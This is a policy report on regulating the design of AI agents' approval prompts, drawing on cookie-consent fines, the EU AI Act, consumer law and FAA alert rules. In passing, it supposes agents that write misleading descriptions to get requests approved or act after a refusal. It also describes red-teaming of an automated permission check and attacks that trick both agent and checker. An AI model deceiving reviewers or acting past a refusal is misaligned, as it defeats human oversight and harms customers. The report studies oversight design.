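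The CNIL has fined companies more for requiring extra clicks to refuse cookies, or for ignoring refusals, than for their use of colour. In January 2022, it announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because they made cookies harder to refuse than to accept (Insurance Journal, 2022).

The CNIL fined Google again in September 2025. Until October 2023, someone creating a Google account needed two clicks to accept cookies for personalised adverts and six to refuse them (CNIL, 2025). Google labelled the short route "express personalisation (1 step)" and the long one "manual personalisation (5 steps)". The CNIL reasoned that people who wanted to refuse would probably take the short route anyway, to start using the service quickly. It found that the way Google offered the choice distorted people's answers.

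The labels may have mattered more than the number of clicks, since extra clicks alone did little to reduce refusals in the German cookie experiment. Google's long route to refusing didn't have "refuse" in its label, and anyone who took it had to work out which of five screens controlled the adverts.

This second Google fine, of €325 million, covered both the account-creation screens and the placing of adverts among people's emails without consent, according to the CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025). The amount reflected the number of people affected, with more than 74 million accounts involved in the cookie breach. The CNIL also considered Google negligent because it had already sanctioned the company over cookies in 2020 and 2021.

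In October 2023, Google added buttons that made refusing as easy as accepting, but the CNIL still found the consent invalid because Google hadn't told people that having an account required accepting some advertising cookies, whether for personalised or generic adverts. The CNIL closed its order against Google in September 2026, according to its *Cookies and tracking devices*.

Several other recent fines involved breaches that a neutral banner would not have prevented. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) describes how the shopping site Shein, which the CNIL fined €150 million, kept setting cookies after people had refused them all. The CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* describes a €750,000 fine for the publisher of Vanity Fair's French site, which set cookies before visitors had answered the banner. In October 2026, two companies in the Fnac Darty retail group received a €7 million fine.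 The CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application* says that their app used a tracker that users hadn't agreed to. An agent would do the equivalent if it sent the email after Ruth had clicked "Refuse". A deployer can only find this kind of breach by checking what the agent did.

### California's symmetry rule

California is stricter than the EU taskforce about colour, but its rule applies to fewer prompts. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, businesses can usually sell or share an adult's personal data until that person opts out, so many websites don't need to ask first. When a business does ask for consent, or offers a way to opt out, the state's regulations require "symmetry in choice", which means the path to the more private option can't be longer, harder or slower than the path to the less private one.

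Under the regulations, for example, a banner offering only "Accept All" and "More Information" isn't symmetrical. Nor is a choice where the "yes" button is larger or has a more eye-catching colour than the "no" button. Under the Act itself, closing a piece of content doesn't count as consent, and neither does agreement obtained through dark patterns.

In the best-known enforcement case, the California Privacy Protection Agency fined the carmaker Honda $632,500 in March 2025, partly because turning off advertising cookies with its privacy tool took two steps while turning them back on took one. The fine also covered other breaches, such as asking people for more information than Honda needed to process their privacy requests.

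Two months later, the agency fined the clothing company Todd Snyder about $345,000. For 40 days, the company's cookie banner had disappeared before visitors could use it to opt out. An outside supplier provided the privacy software, but the agency said this didn't excuse the company from checking that its opt-out worked. A deployer that installs a ready-made approval component could expect the same response if a similar rule covered agents' prompts.

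### Whether the rules changed banners

The GDPR made cookie notices more common. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2019) tracked popular websites across the EU and found that the share with a cookie notice rose by 16 percentage points, to 62.1%, between January 2018 and the end of May, when the GDPR took effect.

The GDPR did much less to make cookie banners neutral. *Dark patterns and cookie banners* (Kramme, Kamke and Hausner) describes a scan of 4,532 popular German websites in July 2021, more than three years after the GDPR took effect. The scan found cookie banners on 2,957 of them. The banners' first screens had 2,656 "accept all" buttons but only 349 "reject all" buttons. Of the 330 banners with both buttons, only 21 gave them the same size and a similar colour.

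The scan may have missed some buttons because it searched for banners by keyword. It also couldn't detect reject options on later screens. But a gap this large is unlikely to be a technical error, and it fits Nouwens and colleagues' finding that only 11.8% of the banners they checked met minimal legal requirements.

The scan also took place before the French fines of 2022 and the taskforce's report, so it shows how little websites had done before regulators began to enforce the rules on refusing. Some evidence suggests that enforcement helped. Du Marais, a CNIL official, told MLex that fines had visibly changed the behaviour of large platforms, and Google did add a button that makes refusing as easy as accepting. But an official has reason to think that the agency's fines work, and smaller websites may have changed less because they are less likely to be fined.

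The effect on consent rates is harder to measure. Aridor, Che and Salz studied data from online travel companies and found that the GDPR reduced the number of consumers a data firm could observe by about 12.5%. This shows that some people used their new right to refuse, but the GDPR changed much more than banner design, so the figure can't isolate the effect of a reject button.

Experiments better show the effect of a "reject all" button on its own. In the ordinary browsing that Farronato and colleagues observed, most people accepted everything even when the button was on the first screen. A high consent rate is therefore poor evidence that a website is breaking the law, and a regulator that measures its success by falling consent rates might wrongly conclude that its rules have failed.

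### The proposed reform of cookie consent

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the cookie rules as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A new Article 88a of the GDPR would require a simple way to refuse, such as a single-click button. After a refusal, a website couldn't ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. The CNIL already considers it good practice to remember both acceptances and refusals for six months.

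Article 88a would remove the consent requirement for some cookies, such as those a website uses to count its own visitors, provided it uses only combined figures. The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen applied this exemption to a French case and concluded that it might cover about two of the six offending cookies. The website would still have broken the law with the others.

A companion article would let people set their preferences once, in a browser or similar software, and require most websites to respect them. This would be a much larger change than equal buttons, and the American experiment suggests it would help people far more.

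The package was still a proposal in April 2026, when the law firm DWF (2026) listed a joint opinion on it from the EU's privacy authorities. Contested EU laws often take well over a year to negotiate, so websites will probably still have to follow the existing rules in December 2026.

### Privacy law and agents' prompts

When Ruth clicks "Allow", she is doing her job and usually isn't giving consent in the GDPR's sense. An email to Martin Hale uses his personal data, so if the firm needed consent, it would have to come from him. The GDPR's rules on consent therefore don't govern how Ruth's prompt looks.

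Consent rules apply when a company treats the reviewer's answer as permission to use the reviewer's own data. Suppose a personal assistant agent asks a woman whether it may pass her medical history to a clinic's booking service, and the company behind the agent relies on her answer as its legal basis for sharing it. The prompt then can't have a pre-ticked box, and if she chooses "Always allow", withdrawing that permission must be as easy as giving it. Many current products might not meet the second requirement, since users often grant lasting permissions with one click but have to search the settings to remove them.

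Other parts of the GDPR might apply indirectly to Ruth's prompt. Article 32 requires a company to protect personal data with appropriate security measures. If a prompt with folded details leads Ruth to send a quote to the wrong Martin Hale, the firm has probably had a personal data breach, and a regulator could ask whether the prompt was a reasonable safeguard.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. European regulators' guidance says a company can't avoid this rule by adding a person whose approval is only a token gesture. If a bank's staff approve every loan refusal an agent proposes, taking under a second each time, a rejected applicant could argue that the agent made the decision. If the prompt was styled to speed up approvals, the bank could lose its defence that a person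 made the decision.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to regulating approval prompts directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems with "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, reject or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

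A bright "Approve" button or a preselected answer could plausibly encourage that bias. But the Act only requires that people be able to stay aware of the bias, not that the interface remove it, so a company might claim that a paragraph in its training manual is enough. The broader requirement of *effective* oversight is a stronger basis for objecting to a prompt, especially if reviewers using it approve most harmful requests in a test.

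Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the instructions say that a reviewer must see the full details before approving, an organisation that folds those details away would probably breach this article. The organisation has more freedom if the instructions don't mention the prompt's appearance.

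The Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than this report has so far, to mean an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A software company that builds an agent and sells it under its own name is normally a "provider", and Article 14 applies to it. A deployer can become a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system, which means changing it in a way that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects whether it meets the Act's requirements. Removing the visible option to refuse might count as a substantial modification, but changing a button from blue to green almost certainly wouldn't.

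Most agents in offices aren't high-risk under the Act. Its list covers uses such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, marking students, policing and running critical infrastructure. It also covers AI used as a safety component in certain products, such as lifts. Sending boiler quotes and ordinary programming aren't on the list. But the same general-purpose agent could become part of a high-risk system if a company set it up to reject job applicants.

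These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under that timetable, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet in December 2026.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI systems of any risk level that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An agent that wrote misleading descriptions to get its requests approved might fall under this ban. A deployer's choice of button colour almost certainly doesn't, because the styling isn't a technique of the AI system and harm from colour alone would be hard to prove.

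### Rules against manipulative design

The wording of Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act seems to cover approval prompts. It forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It also lets the Commission write guidelines on specific practices, including making one answer more prominent than another.

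The article's scope is much narrower than its wording suggests because it covers only *online platforms*, which are services that store information for their users and make it available to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. An agent in office software doesn't qualify. The article also exempts small companies and practices already covered by the GDPR or the EU's main consumer protection law. Farronato and colleagues describe the Act as a ban on manipulative banner designs, but because of this last exception, the GDPR governs most disputes about cookie consent.

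The Commission has used the article at least once, in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million partly because the site's blue tick misled people about whether X had verified an account. The article could also apply if a social network's own agent asked users to approve a post, but the Commission would have to show that the prompt's styling impaired users' choices.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more useful for consumers. It forbids businesses to mislead or unduly pressure people in ways that change what they buy, so it applies to an agent's prompt when a business uses the prompt to sell something to a consumer. It doesn't protect Ruth, who is approving requests at work.

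The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act, which would add rules on dark patterns and addictive design. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The act won't bind deployers until Parliament and the member states adopt it, which could take years.

In the United States, the main federal tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A design is *deceptive* if it's likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It's *unfair* if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Neither test requires a neutral prompt, so a company can make one button brighter than another as long as the result isn't deceptive or unfair.

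The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied these tests to buttons. Farronato and colleagues mention its cases against Amazon and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. The FTC alleged that Fortnite's confusing button layout let players buy things by accident with a single press, sometimes while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds. A consumer's AI agent could make the same kind of unwanted purchase if accidentally pressing Enter counted as approval.

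The Amazon case concerned people who signed up for its Prime subscription without meaning to and then had trouble cancelling. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and refunds. It also had to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime. The FTC can therefore dictate the design of a particular company's prompt, but usually only after the harm has happened.

The table applies these laws to six kinds of restyled prompt.

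| Prompt | Does the law limit its styling? |
|---|---|
| A person lets a company use their own personal data | Covered by the GDPR when the company relies on consent, and by California's symmetry rule when that state's law requires consent |
| A consumer approves a purchase | Covered if the design misleads or manipulates; arguable if one button is only brighter |
| A recruiter in the EU approves an agent's rejections of job applicants | Covered by the AI Act once its high-risk rules apply; arguably covered now by Article 22 of the GDPR |
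| A social network's agent asks a user to approve a post | Arguably covered by the Digital Services Act |
| Ruth approves an email or a refund at work | Not covered directly; a GDPR duty to protect customers' data may apply |
| A programmer approves a command on a work computer | Generally not covered |

The last two rows describe a large share of the approval prompts people see today. The boiler firm could legally make all five changes to Ruth's refund prompt unless its contract with a supplier forbade them. It would mainly face legal trouble if a mistake harmed a customer.

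### Order buttons and Apple's prompts

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a button that places a paid order must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise, the customer isn't bound. In a 2022 case, a man booked hotel rooms through Booking.com by clicking a button whose label meant "complete booking", and the hotel charged him €2,240 when he didn't arrive. The Court of Justice ruled that only the words on the button count, not the information around it. It left the German court to decide whether those words made the duty to pay clear enough.

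The Directive also entitles customers to a refund if a seller adds an extra charge through a preselected option that they have to remove. It doesn't require the order button to have any particular colour.

The wording rule is harder to apply when an agent clicks the website's order button itself. The customer might then see only the agent's approval prompt, and the Directive is unclear on whether that prompt must mention payment. A label such as "Pay €180" would be an easy precaution and clearer than "Continue".

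Competition authorities have objected to prompts that make *accepting* too hard. Apple requires iPhone apps to show a standard prompt before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it implemented this requirement, though the authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy. Apple's prompt didn't satisfy European privacy law by itself, so apps also had to show their own consent request. As a result, people had to accept tracking twice but only had to refuse it once. Italy's competition authority fined Apple about €98 million on similar grounds in December 2025.

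These cases suggest that protective styling also has legal risks when a powerful company imposes it on competitors. If the maker of an operating system required two approvals for other companies' agents but only one for its own, it could face the same complaint.

A court in the United States has gone further and required neutral wording. In 2021, the judge in Epic Games's case against Apple ordered Apple to let apps direct customers to other ways to pay. Apple then showed a full-screen warning to anyone who followed such a link, and internal messages showed that staff favoured wording because it sounded "scary". In April 2025, the judge found Apple in contempt and allowed it to show only a neutral message that the user was going to a third party's site. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but reopened the question of what commission Apple could charge.

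## Should approval prompts be legally required to be neutral?

The American court's order on neutral wording bound only Apple. A general rule would require every deployer to make approval and refusal equally prominent and equally easy to choose, and to preselect neither. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) come close to proposing such a rule. They studied 22 agent systems and identified six features that governments could regulate, such as a way to interrupt the agent and user-written rules about when it must ask for approval. Equal treatment of approval and refusal isn't among the six, so the case for neutral prompts rests partly on arguments about other interfaces.

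### The case for a rule

Feng and colleagues want regulation even for features that users like, because developers may otherwise remove them for convenience, under market pressure or after an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users. Teams that judge approval prompts by how many tasks get finished face the same pressure. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative design in consumer products follows predictably from business models that depend on keeping people engaged, and that companies' advantage in power and information makes it easier. Office agents don't depend on engagement in that way, so the argument probably applies best to suppliers that charge per completed task.

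The argument from incentives depends on harm to people other than the deployer. If deployers bore all the harm from their mistakes, they would have good reason to fix their own prompts. But when Ruth's agent sends a quote to the wrong Martin Hale, the intended recipient loses some privacy, and he can't negotiate for a better prompt because he doesn't know the prompt exists. Economists use the same reasoning to justify regulating pollution, though applying it to approval prompts is an inference. It also makes the case for a rule much weaker when an agent can damage only the deployer's own files.

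Reviewers also can't easily notice bias. Ruth sees only one version of the prompt and has nothing to compare it with. In the American cookie experiment, Farronato and colleagues found that 30.8% of participants varied their answers between websites when the banner was neutral, and 68.9% did when the designs varied. Some of that increase may only reflect the larger number of choices counted. The British participants even felt slightly more in control when the banner hid the refuse button. A regulator that relied on reviewers' complaints could therefore miss biased prompts for a long time.

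Finally, a recorded approval may shift blame to the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses someone who reviews 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approves mistaken freezes on customers' accounts. It argues that under the GDPR, the company remains accountable and the approvals are evidence that its oversight was badly designed. It uses Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person whose role is to take the blame for a system's failure without having the authority or information to prevent it. No court has yet divided responsibility between the company behind an agent and the person who reviews its actions.

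Even if the boiler firm stayed liable to its customers, it could discipline Ruth. A log entry such as "Approved by Ruth, 10:42" would help it do so, especially if nobody kept a copy of what was on her screen. Requiring deployers to keep that copy would protect people like her at little expense, whether or not the law also regulates button colours.

Reviewers may not blame the designers. *Don't blame me* (2026) tested how decision support affects people's sense of responsibility by having 274 participants monitor a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. Participants' views of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change between conditions. Decision support isn't styling, but the result is a slight reason to doubt that Ruth would notice when a screen's designer deserved part of the blame.

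### Objections to a neutrality rule

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term *choice architecture* in their 2008 book *Nudge*, argue that nobody can present options without influencing the choice. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and Ruth's prompt has to put "Allow" on one side of "Cancel". Even the neutral banner in the American experiment listed "accept all" above "reject all".

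A rule doesn't need to require perfect neutrality, which Thaler and Sunstein are right to call impossible. An inspector can measure button sizes, count clicks and check for preselected answers. The remaining influences, such as the order of the buttons, changed cookie choices much less than hiding an answer did. Thaler and Sunstein's argument also gives the public a reason to care who chooses the design. They want designers to help people make the choices those people would themselves judge best, and a deployer that maximises completed tasks has a different aim.

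Another objection is that colour has too little effect to be worth regulating. The cookie experiments support this where colour pushes people towards the answer they usually give. One reply is that when refusals are rare, even a small shift can remove a large share of them. Complying would also be easy, since the deployer only has to give both buttons the same style. But nobody has shown that a brighter "Approve" makes people approve more harmful requests, and a colour rule would lead to arguments about shades and contrast. The objection is therefore a good reason to first spend enforcement money on prompts that hide an answer, but a weaker reason to leave colour out of the rule.

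Fixed rules can also keep bad designs in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left its February 1977 rule on cockpit alerts unamended for almost 34 years. By then, according to the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the rule still prescribed separate coloured lights, although manufacturers had developed more effective integrated displays. Companies had to do extra work to get those displays approved. Agents' interfaces change far faster than aircraft, so a detailed rule about them could be out of date within a year.

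Lawmakers can write rules that are easier to update. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Article 10 would forbid businesses that deal with consumers from designing online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate them (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). An annex would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without a new act of Parliament and Council. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this power and recommends extending it to the whole list of banned practices, including those outside digital markets.

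Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, similarly suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that what companies must do can change as the evidence does. But then a deployer can't be sure that a prompt that complies today will still comply next year.

The new Act wouldn't settle whether approval prompts must be neutral. It is only a proposal, and it covers dealings between businesses and consumers, while Ruth is at work. Sibony and colleagues say people still need to examine how well it would protect consumers who use AI agents.

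People can also fail to read a prompt whose options look equal. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that companies tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing so. They add that long use of automated systems weakens the attention and skill that oversight needs. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, similarly complains that the proposed Act leaves too much responsibility with users.

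A neutrality rule could still be worthwhile if it removed only one cause of bad approvals. The greater danger is that it could give false reassurance. The boiler firm could show a regulator two identical buttons and consider its oversight adequate, even if its staff approved nearly everything. To prevent this, the law would have to state that a neutral layout doesn't prove that oversight works.

### When the safer answer should stand out

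A strict neutrality rule would have banned Google's redesigned browser warning, which made many more people turn back from suspicious websites. This is the hardest objection to answer, because the warning was deliberately biased and probably protected people. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to slow people down with more "strategic points of friction", and deployers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. Their position paper draws on older research into automation, so it doesn't show how well such friction works on people who supervise agents.

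Whether a prompt should be neutral or protective depends on what makes an answer right. When a prompt asks for *consent*, the right answer is the one the person prefers. If a woman is happy for a clinic's booking service to see her medical history, a design that pushes her to refuse works against her. In Farronato and colleagues' model of cookie consent, people who usually want to share data would be about $2.18 a week worse off if a browser refused all cookies on everyone's behalf than if they made one choice for the whole browser themselves.

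In *oversight*, an action can be wrong however the reviewer feels when she clicks. Deleting the customer database would harm the boiler firm and its customers even if Ruth happily approved it. One of the two mistakes also does far more harm than the other, so a designer can reasonably favour the less harmful one.

How far to favour it is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose protective styling lowers the unsafe approval rate by *a* and the legitimate approval rate by *b*. If *H* is the cost of approving a harmful request and *B* is the cost of refusing a legitimate one, the styling is worthwhile when:

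*H* / *B* > (1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa*)

Preselecting "reject" in the German access review lowered the two rates by 5.7 and 6.5 percentage points. With those figures, the break-even points are:

| Share of requests that are harmful | How many times costlier a harmful approval must be than a mistaken refusal |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,140 |
| 1 in 50 | about 56 |
| 1 in 5 | about 4.6 |

Suppose one in 50 of Ruth's emails is harmful and refusing a wanted one wastes a minute of her time. Protective styling is then worthwhile only if a harmful email does as much harm as wasting nearly an hour. If software can pick out a group of requests in which one in five is harmful, protective styling is worthwhile for much smaller harms. The figures come from students reviewing access rights, so they illustrate the method rather than predict what Ruth would do. Still, they suggest that protective styling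 is much better suited to requests already flagged as risky than to all requests.

Some prompts serve as both consent and oversight. When a consumer's agent asks whether to buy travel insurance, the right answer depends mostly on what the consumer wants, but an unwanted purchase also costs money. A neutral prompt with the price in large type would serve both purposes.

A law that allowed protective styling would also have to stop companies from abusing the exception. Suppose a gym's agent asks a member to confirm that she wants to cancel her membership. The gym could make "Keep my membership" bright blue and say that it was protecting her from a hasty mistake. The law could allow protective styling only for a public list of actions that are hard to undo or that expose other people's data, and never where the deployer earns money from a refusal. This solution is an inference from these examples,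 not a published proposal.

California's symmetry rule already allows some designs that favor privacy, because its limit on effort doesn't stop a business from making the less private option harder to reach.

### Colour rules in the cockpit

The FAA requires unequal emphasis for alerts in transport category aeroplanes, the class that includes airliners. The current rule is in *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022).

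| Alert | What the crew must do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice and respond immediately | Red |
| Caution | Notice immediately and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Be aware, and possibly respond afterwards | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must also reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Manufacturers must limit other uses of red, amber and yellow on the flight deck, and those uses must not interfere with the alerts. The FAA explained in 2010 that it wanted to protect the meaning of these colours and keep pilots from becoming desensitised to them. A manufacturer has to show an operational need for any other use, and marketing typically doesn't qualify. By the same reasoning, a deployer whose brand colour is red should be wary of using it for every "Approve" button.

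Aircraft makers contested the details. Airbus asked to use red for certain failures that need an immediate response only during some operations. The FAA refused because pilots would lose time working out which kind of red flag they were looking at. The agency had also proposed banning amber and yellow for advisories. Boeing and Airbus replied that no known accident or incident had come from confusing an advisory with a caution, and that few colours were available. The FAA then dropped the ban and only recommended a separate colour where possible. Regulators could treat button colours in the same way, with strict rules where confusion could slow an urgent response and looser ones where manufacturers can point to a lack of known accidents or incidents.

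The rule also requires a way for the crew to suppress a faulty alert that is distracting enough to interfere with flying. But the control can't be so easy to reach that a pilot might operate it by accident or through "habitual reflexive action". The same concern applies to an approval prompt that lets a stray press of Enter send a £180 refund.

Cockpit colours, however, show how urgent a problem is, not which of two buttons to press. An equivalent rule for approval prompts would reserve red for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database, and could still require "Approve" and "Refuse" to look the same. This might provide some of the intended benefit of protective styling without favouring either answer, although no experiment has tested it on them.

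Such a rule would also be harder to make work in an office. Colours help only if the software classifies actions correctly, and Ruth would soon learn to ignore red if it appeared on every routine command. The FAA requires manufacturers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts for much the same reason. Unlike pilots, most reviewers are not trained in what each alert means. The FAA also approves an aircraft's design before it enters service, whereas no authority approves ordinary office software in advance.

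### The cost of tedious prompts

If a prompt makes approval tedious, people may switch it off. Anthropic reports that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to let shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent of users allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted the automated check because tedious prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether.

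These users were avoiding ordinary prompts. Prompts designed to slow users down would probably lead more people to avoid them, although Anthropic's figures can't show how many.

It wouldn't take many to cancel the benefit. In the access review, preselecting "reject" raised the share of excessive rights that people caught from about 75% to 80%. If about one reviewer in 15 responded to such a change by turning prompts off, the total caught would fall back to where it started. (This assumes that those reviewers were as good as the rest and that nothing replaced the prompts.)

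Deployers could respond in the same way. If the law regulates how a prompt looks but not when an agent has to ask for approval, the easiest way to comply may be to have the agent stop asking. Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators test how interface rules affect users to catch unintended results like this one.

### Five possible policies

The table compares five policies a government could adopt. No country has tried any of them on agents' approval prompts in general, so the table's judgements are inferences from evidence on other prompts.

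| Policy | What it would fix | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Require equal emphasis and effort | Brighter "Approve" buttons, hidden refusals and preselected answers | Folded details and unread prompts; it would also ban useful protective styling |
| Ban only obstruction of refusals and defaults that favour approval | The changes with the largest measured effects on cookie choices | Colour, slanted wording, folded details and unread prompts |
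| Require a standard prompt that deployers can't restyle | All restyling by deployers | Flaws in the standard and misleading descriptions of actions |
| Require tests and publish the results | Any design that leads people to approve harmful requests, whatever the cause | Harms that the test requests don't cover |
| Use fewer prompts, with limits set in advance or automated checks | Fatigue, and many harmful actions that reviewers overlook | Cases that depend on what the user wants, and bias in the remaining prompts |

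*Equal emphasis and effort* is the easiest policy to check compliance with, and California's rule on privacy choices shows that a legislature or agency can write such a requirement. Its main fault is that it forbids a bright "Refuse" button on a request to delete a database just as strictly as a bright "Approve" button. An exception for dangerous actions would fix that but make the rule more complicated.

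*Banning only obstruction and pro-approval defaults* is close to the position European privacy authorities reached on cookie banners. For Ruth's refund prompt, it would rule out a hidden "Refuse", an Enter key that approves and a pre-ticked "Always allow" box. It would still allow designs like Google's. On present evidence, it is the best candidate for a legal minimum. This assumes that people treat an agent's prompts somewhat like cookie banners.

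Deployers who wanted more approvals could switch to slanted wording or folded details instead. According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 29 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the Act's chapter on digital fairness. A law on approval prompts could include a similar ban to prevent this kind of evasion.

With a *standard prompt*, the operating system or the agent's maker would design the prompt, and the deployer would supply only the facts. One carefully tested design could serve thousands of deployers that can't afford tests of their own. Reviewers would also find the buttons in the same place in every program. That would help them, but they might eventually stop looking, since Böhme and Köpsell's experiment suggests that people accept familiar-looking boxes automatically. Any mistake in the standard would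 affect everyone at once, and the company that controlled it could favour its own agents, as competition authorities suspected Apple of doing. The deployer could also still describe an action misleadingly, for example by writing "Send quote" for one that sends the whole customer file.

A major advantage of *compulsory testing* is that it measures how well reviewers tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. A deployer could use any colours it liked if its reviewers caught enough of the harmful requests and approved enough of the legitimate ones. The law would have to set a minimum rate for each.

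In aviation, the FAA usually expects an evaluation in a simulator or in flight when a manufacturer wants to use alert colours for something else, because the effect depends on the whole flight deck. For the alert lights themselves, manufacturers typically show compliance with a written description of each one, according to guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2013). The FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010) gives further advice on showing that an alerting system complies. A law on agents could likewise require a short checklist for ordinary prompts and an experiment for prompts for dangerous actions.

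The tester should also keep the test requests secret. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test its automated check. Apollo found weaknesses, then tried the improved version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement is more convincing because Anthropic couldn't tune the check to those attacks. Feng and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes and outside evaluators could verify whether agents' interfaces comply with the law. The duty to test should probably fall on companies that supply prompts to many deployers.

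*Fewer prompts* has the most support among people who study or build these systems, but they disagree about what should replace the removed prompts. Farronato and colleagues conclude that rules on banner design aren't enough by themselves, because a single choice for the whole browser would help people much more. Anthropic prefers an automated check. Wang and colleagues favour *risk-adaptive approval*, which lets low-risk actions go ahead but still requires a person's permission for high-risk ones. They cite a research system called RTBAS that prevented every targeted attack in controlled experiments while making the agent only 2% less useful.

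Wang and colleagues oppose letting a model make the whole decision, partly because an attacker who can trick the agent may also be able to trick the model that checks it. When they surveyed products in April 2026, they found none that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Four months later, Anthropic made its check the default for many customers.

One weakness of limits set in advance is that they tend to grow. Wang and colleagues found only two systems that let people narrow them again. A law could require lasting permissions to expire after a fixed period or, as the GDPR already requires for consent, to be as easy to withdraw as to grant.

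Cutting the number of prompts would make the design of the remaining ones more important. If software handled the routine emails and Ruth saw only 20 requests a month, most of them risky, hiding the "Refuse" option could do more damage per prompt than it does among 1,000 mostly harmless requests. She might also have time to read all 20. A government could therefore encourage automated checks and still ban obstruction and pro-approval defaults in the remaining prompts.
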